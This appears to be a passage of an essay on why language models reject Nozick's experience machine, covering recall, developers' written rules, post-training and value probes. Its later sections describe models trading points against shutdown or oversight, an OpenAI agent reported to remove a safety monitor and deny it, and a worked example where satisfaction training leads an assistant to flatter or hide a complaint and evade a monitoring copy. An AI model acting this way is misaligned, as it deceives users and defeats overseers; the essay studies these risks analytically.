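In a footnote to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers names 29 people, including Nozick, who have stated or implied that the machine refutes hedonism or every theory on which only experiences count. Their works date from 1980 to 2011, and he calls the list "just a sample". Weijers rejects this use of the scenario. A model trained on such texts has probably seen far more arguments for refusing than for plugging in. The prompt in the Opper poll made recall easy, because it named the machine and borrowed Nozick's examples.

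In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever far more often when the prompt described the problem than when it only named it. The rate rose almost as much when he kept the name and asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, so the name alone did not cause the low rate. Describing a famous dilemma in its usual terms also leaves it recognisable, so comparing the two prompts is not a good test of recall.

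Schröder and colleagues provide better evidence with their reworded moral scenarios. Models agreed with people less on these than on the originals, which were in the models' training data or close to it. Recall therefore probably explains some of the agreement between models and people, at least for the older models in that study.

A new version of the machine might offer Elena, the unhappy accountant, a lifelong sleep in which she dreams of loyal friends and believes the dream is real. A capable model could still recognise this as Nozick's case. Researchers should therefore ask the model afterwards, in a separate conversation, whether the scenario resembles a known thought experiment, and analyse the versions it recognises separately from the rest.

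### Developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview" and to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user", but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection".

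OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may help users reflect, but it must not treat a prediction of what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. Under that rule, a model certain that Elena would come to love the experience machine would still need her agreement.

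These rules explain objections to forced bliss better than they explain refusals to plug in. Respect for autonomy implies letting an informed adult enter the machine, and a hedonist could say that people in the machine flourish. But Anthropic also mentions encouraging "genuine connection" and supporting a person's growth as signs of real care, and these resemble the reasons several models gave for refusing.

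The dates also limit what the documents can explain. OpenAI published the current Spec after the Opper poll, but its *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the aim to "maximize users' autonomy". Both versions and the 2026 constitution were published after the January 2025 poll, in which five models refused, so they could not have influenced those refusals, although earlier training may have taught the models similar lessons.

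Neither company claims that its models always follow the rules. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

### What post-training can change

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, showed experimentally that post-training can change a model's stated values. They started with base models, which have had no post-training. The three they used were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For training, they took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained copies of each model on eleven mixtures, with one group supplying from 0% to 100% of the answers,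 and measured

*agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group*

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mixture of answers in their training data. If one group supplied 70% of the training answers, its share of the model's matching answers would typically exceed 70%. On questions the training did not cover, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less, and the shift levelled off when the mixture was very one-sided. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the training mixture.

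A developer could therefore influence a model's verdict on the experience machine without mentioning it, by training the model on questions about honesty or consent. How far this effect would reach is uncertain, because the questions Liu and colleagues left out of training came from the same collection of surveys as the ones they trained on, and a tank that provides a lifetime of bliss is a much less familiar subject.

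They also found that models trained on another model's output picked up its preferences, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. This happened between model families as well as within them. If developers train on output from one another's models, a refusal that only one developer taught could spread to the others' models.

Post-training also builds on what a model has already learned. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent five kinds of moral concern separately before post-training, which then strengthens or weakens them selectively. This shows that a base model has what it needs to make a moral judgment, but not how it would judge the machine. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score replies during post-training, inherit some of their values from the base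 models they are built from. A model's refusal of the experience machine could therefore come from pretraining, even if a reward model reinforced it later.

Cheung and colleagues found biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without post-training. These biases, rather than a view about reality, could explain some of the refusals.

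To test this, researchers could give a model, before and after post-training, an unfinished story that stops at "When the clinic offered her a permanent place in the machine, Elena", and compare the probabilities of "accepted" and "refused". If only the post-trained version favoured "refused", that would suggest the preference came from post-training. If both versions did, the cause could be either recall or a general grasp of human values, and a disguised story could help to distinguish between them.

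### Agreement between developers

The eleven models that refused the machine came from seven developers, so the refusals probably did not all come from one company's rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, yet models from both companies refused.

Studies of broader moral views disagree about how alike the models are. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families most often chose care and fairness from six moral options and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty, but that these preferences were not robust. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grew as models became more capable. The two results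 may be compatible, since models can share top choices but differ in how strongly they weigh them. If Kirgis is right, newer models could agree about Nozick's famous experience machine and still disagree about a new scenario.

The best sign that models have a general grasp of what people value is that GPT-5.4 inferred most people's preferences between invented life stories before the researchers had published the human answers. Schröder and colleagues' results are evidence against such a grasp. *Value Entanglement* (2026) also provides evidence against it, reporting that some models' internal measures of moral goodness are correlated with those of grammatical correctness or economic value, both before and after post-training. These models have therefore learned a sense of "good" that mixes things people keep apart, which could cause errors in unfamiliar cases.

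The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Models probably learned from text both the standard refusal and much of what people value, and post-training probably made them state the refusal more firmly. How much each contributes is unknown, and it matters most for scenarios that philosophers have not discussed.

### Choices in a points game

A model's answer that people should not be made happy by force might change when another goal conflicts with it. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a game to test whether eight models make consistent trade-offs, but the stakes were for the model rather than a user.

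In each prompt, the model could choose 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and its stated goal was to maximise its points. In five versions, choosing 3 would also bring something that might be bad for the model: shutdown, possible deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight. In the sixth, choosing 2 would bring free time. The intensity of these consequences ranged from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at every level, for a total of 26,400 replies.

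Mikaelson and colleagues estimated how the chance of choosing 3 changed with intensity:

*log-odds of choosing 3 = a + b × intensity*

If *b* is negative, the model gives up points more often as the intensity rises. The switching point, −*a*/*b*, is the intensity at which the model is equally likely to choose 3 or something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5's switching point for deletion was 4.5, so it stopped taking the points once the chance of deletion reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped at the smallest chance above zero.

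They then classified the 48 combinations of model and stake by the size and regularity of the change.

| Pattern | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large, smooth change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Clear change, usually at one threshold | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak or irregular change | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the top two rows, 10.4% of combinations, as coherent preferences. This probably understates the models' consistency, because a model that chooses 3 at every intensity falls in the bottom row even though it follows the prompt exactly. The one smooth result may also be unreliable, because the printed prompt for restricted capabilities mistakenly defines the intensity scale in terms of shutdown time.

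In a second experiment, researchers told the models that this was the final round, to see whether they had been avoiding drawbacks only to keep earning points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and this test used a fifth as many replies.

An earlier version of the game, by Keeling and colleagues (2024), stipulated that some choices would bring pain or pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure, while Claude 3.5 gave them up to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o also refused the experience machine. Those choices are consistent, since someone can value pleasure and still reject a life of illusion. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a model gives pleasure in other decisions.

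Nobody carried out the shutdowns or granted the free time, so both games measured hypothetical choices. They can show that a model's stated choices are inconsistent with each other, but not how it would act with real power over people.

### A distinction that did not change choices

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, examined a model's internals to see whether it used a distinction that it represented. They studied the realization effect in gambling. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, perhaps because they can still break even, but less once the money has changed hands.

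They first asked 25 models to name a wager and a level of risk after various gains and losses, and collected 54,450 replies. The models' answers changed with the descriptions, but not as people's do. For example, the models wagered more after larger realised losses, whereas people tend to wager less. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not enough to show that a model reasons as people do.

Walsh and Barkett then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose internal activity they could record. At one of its layers, they calculated

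*direction = average activity for realised outcomes − average activity for paper outcomes*

The researchers built this direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the model's internal activity lay further along the direction for the realised outcome, so the activity reflected the distinction.

If the distinction controlled the model's choices, pushing its activity in that direction should have changed its wagers, and pushing the opposite way should have changed them in the opposite direction. Walsh and Barkett tested this on 648 prompts. The median change in both wager and risk was zero at every strength of push. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, whichever way they pushed.

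The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only one layer of one small model, and a different intervention might have worked. It also isn't clear that Gemma understood the distinction between realised and paper outcomes. When Walsh and Barkett asked it directly which kind an outcome was, it was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, though some of those prompts accidentally repeated the instructions. The direction may have tracked a difference in wording that the model hardly used for anything.

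A similar experiment could look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates real happiness from induced happiness. To show that this direction affects what the model recommends, researchers would also have to change the activity along it and see whether the model became more or less willing to deceive a user for the user's comfort.

### What reliable refusals would show

An old worry about powerful AI is that, if people told it to make them happy, it would drug them or put them in tanks. Some people find the models' rejection of forced bliss reassuring. They argue that a model that reliably rejects it, including in new scenarios, has evidently learned that people want more than pleasant feelings. If asked to make a city happier, the model could use this knowledge to interpret the request, and would be unlikely to treat sedation as a way to fulfil it. Language models also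 often plan in words, so the judgments they express can enter directly into their plans.

A sceptic can accept that the model may have all this knowledge and still question which considerations determine its actions. A confidence trickster, for example, understands what victims value and uses that understanding against them. The model's training may have rewarded something other than acting on its stated views.

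*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three answers that people in this dispute often conflate: what a model judges morally right, what it predicts people would do, and what it decides. Even the model's decision is still an answer to a question. As an example of real conduct, Constantin cites OpenAI's statement that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The company said this a week before it published its new Spec, which asks for honesty. This incident shows that conduct can differ from written rules, but not how often that happens.

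Stated views can also be less firm than they look. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues studied versions of Llama that favoured Republican answers after two stages of training. An intervention meant to override that preference changed 2% of answers when the first stage had also favoured Republicans, and 10% when the first stage had been neutral. Similarly, two models could both refuse forced bliss in a poll but differ in how easily an instruction would change their answers.

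The two sides mostly disagree about how far good judgment carries over into action. Reliable refusals are evidence that a model doesn't confuse pleasure with what people want, but they are much weaker evidence that it will act on the difference if training has rewarded it for ignoring it. Easy cases reveal little about whether a model has this second problem. Mowshowitz similarly criticises the new Spec because many of its examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

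### A model rewarded for satisfaction

Suppose an assistant manages Elena's email. It is asked 100 times whether anyone may make people happy without their consent, and it answers "no" every time. Users rate their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5 each evening, and its developer trains it to raise that rating. One morning a client sends a justified complaint about Elena's work. The assistant can show her the complaint and assess it frankly, show it and assure her that the client is wrong, or hide it.

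Many training methods reward high scores but penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. The best compromise between the two is

*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(average score ÷ β)*

A smaller β means more pressure to raise the score. The figures in the table are invented, and the last three columns are calculated from the formula.

| Action | Average score | Before training | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
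|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank assessment | 3.6 | 70% | 33% | 9% | under 1% |
| False reassurance | 4.2 | 29% | 61% | 73% | 35% |
| Hide the complaint | 4.6 | 1% | 6% | 19% | 65% |

Moderate pressure mostly produces flattery. Under the strongest pressure, the assistant usually hides the complaint, which it almost never did before training.

A model trained to satisfy users might still condemn forced bliss every time someone asks. Few users would raise the subject, and those who did would probably rate a condemnation highly. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the training could change the model's stated view, but the model could score well without that change.

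Hiding an email is far milder than connecting someone to a machine, and Elena can stop using the assistant if she finds out. But she feels better only because she lacks information that she never agreed to give up. The assistant may correctly predict that she would object. A better understanding of her values would not change its behaviour, because the score depends on how she feels that evening.

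The developer could change what it rewards. Suppose Elena scores the assistant only after learning everything it did, and the average scores become 3.9 for frankness, 3.0 for false reassurance and 1.5 for hiding. With β at 0.2, the assistant would be frank more than 99% of the time. This method comes closer to Anthropic's test of what people would endorse on reflection, but somebody has to discover what the assistant did and tell her.

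The developer could also use the model's stated judgment by having a second copy read the assistant's records and deduct 2 points whenever it found a hidden message. If the copy catches a share *q* of hidden messages, hiding scores an average of 4.6 − 2*q*, which is less than the 3.6 for frankness only when *q* is above 50%. At 40%, hiding scores 3.8, so training would still favour it. Training would also favour whatever ways of hiding messages the second copy was least likely to notice.
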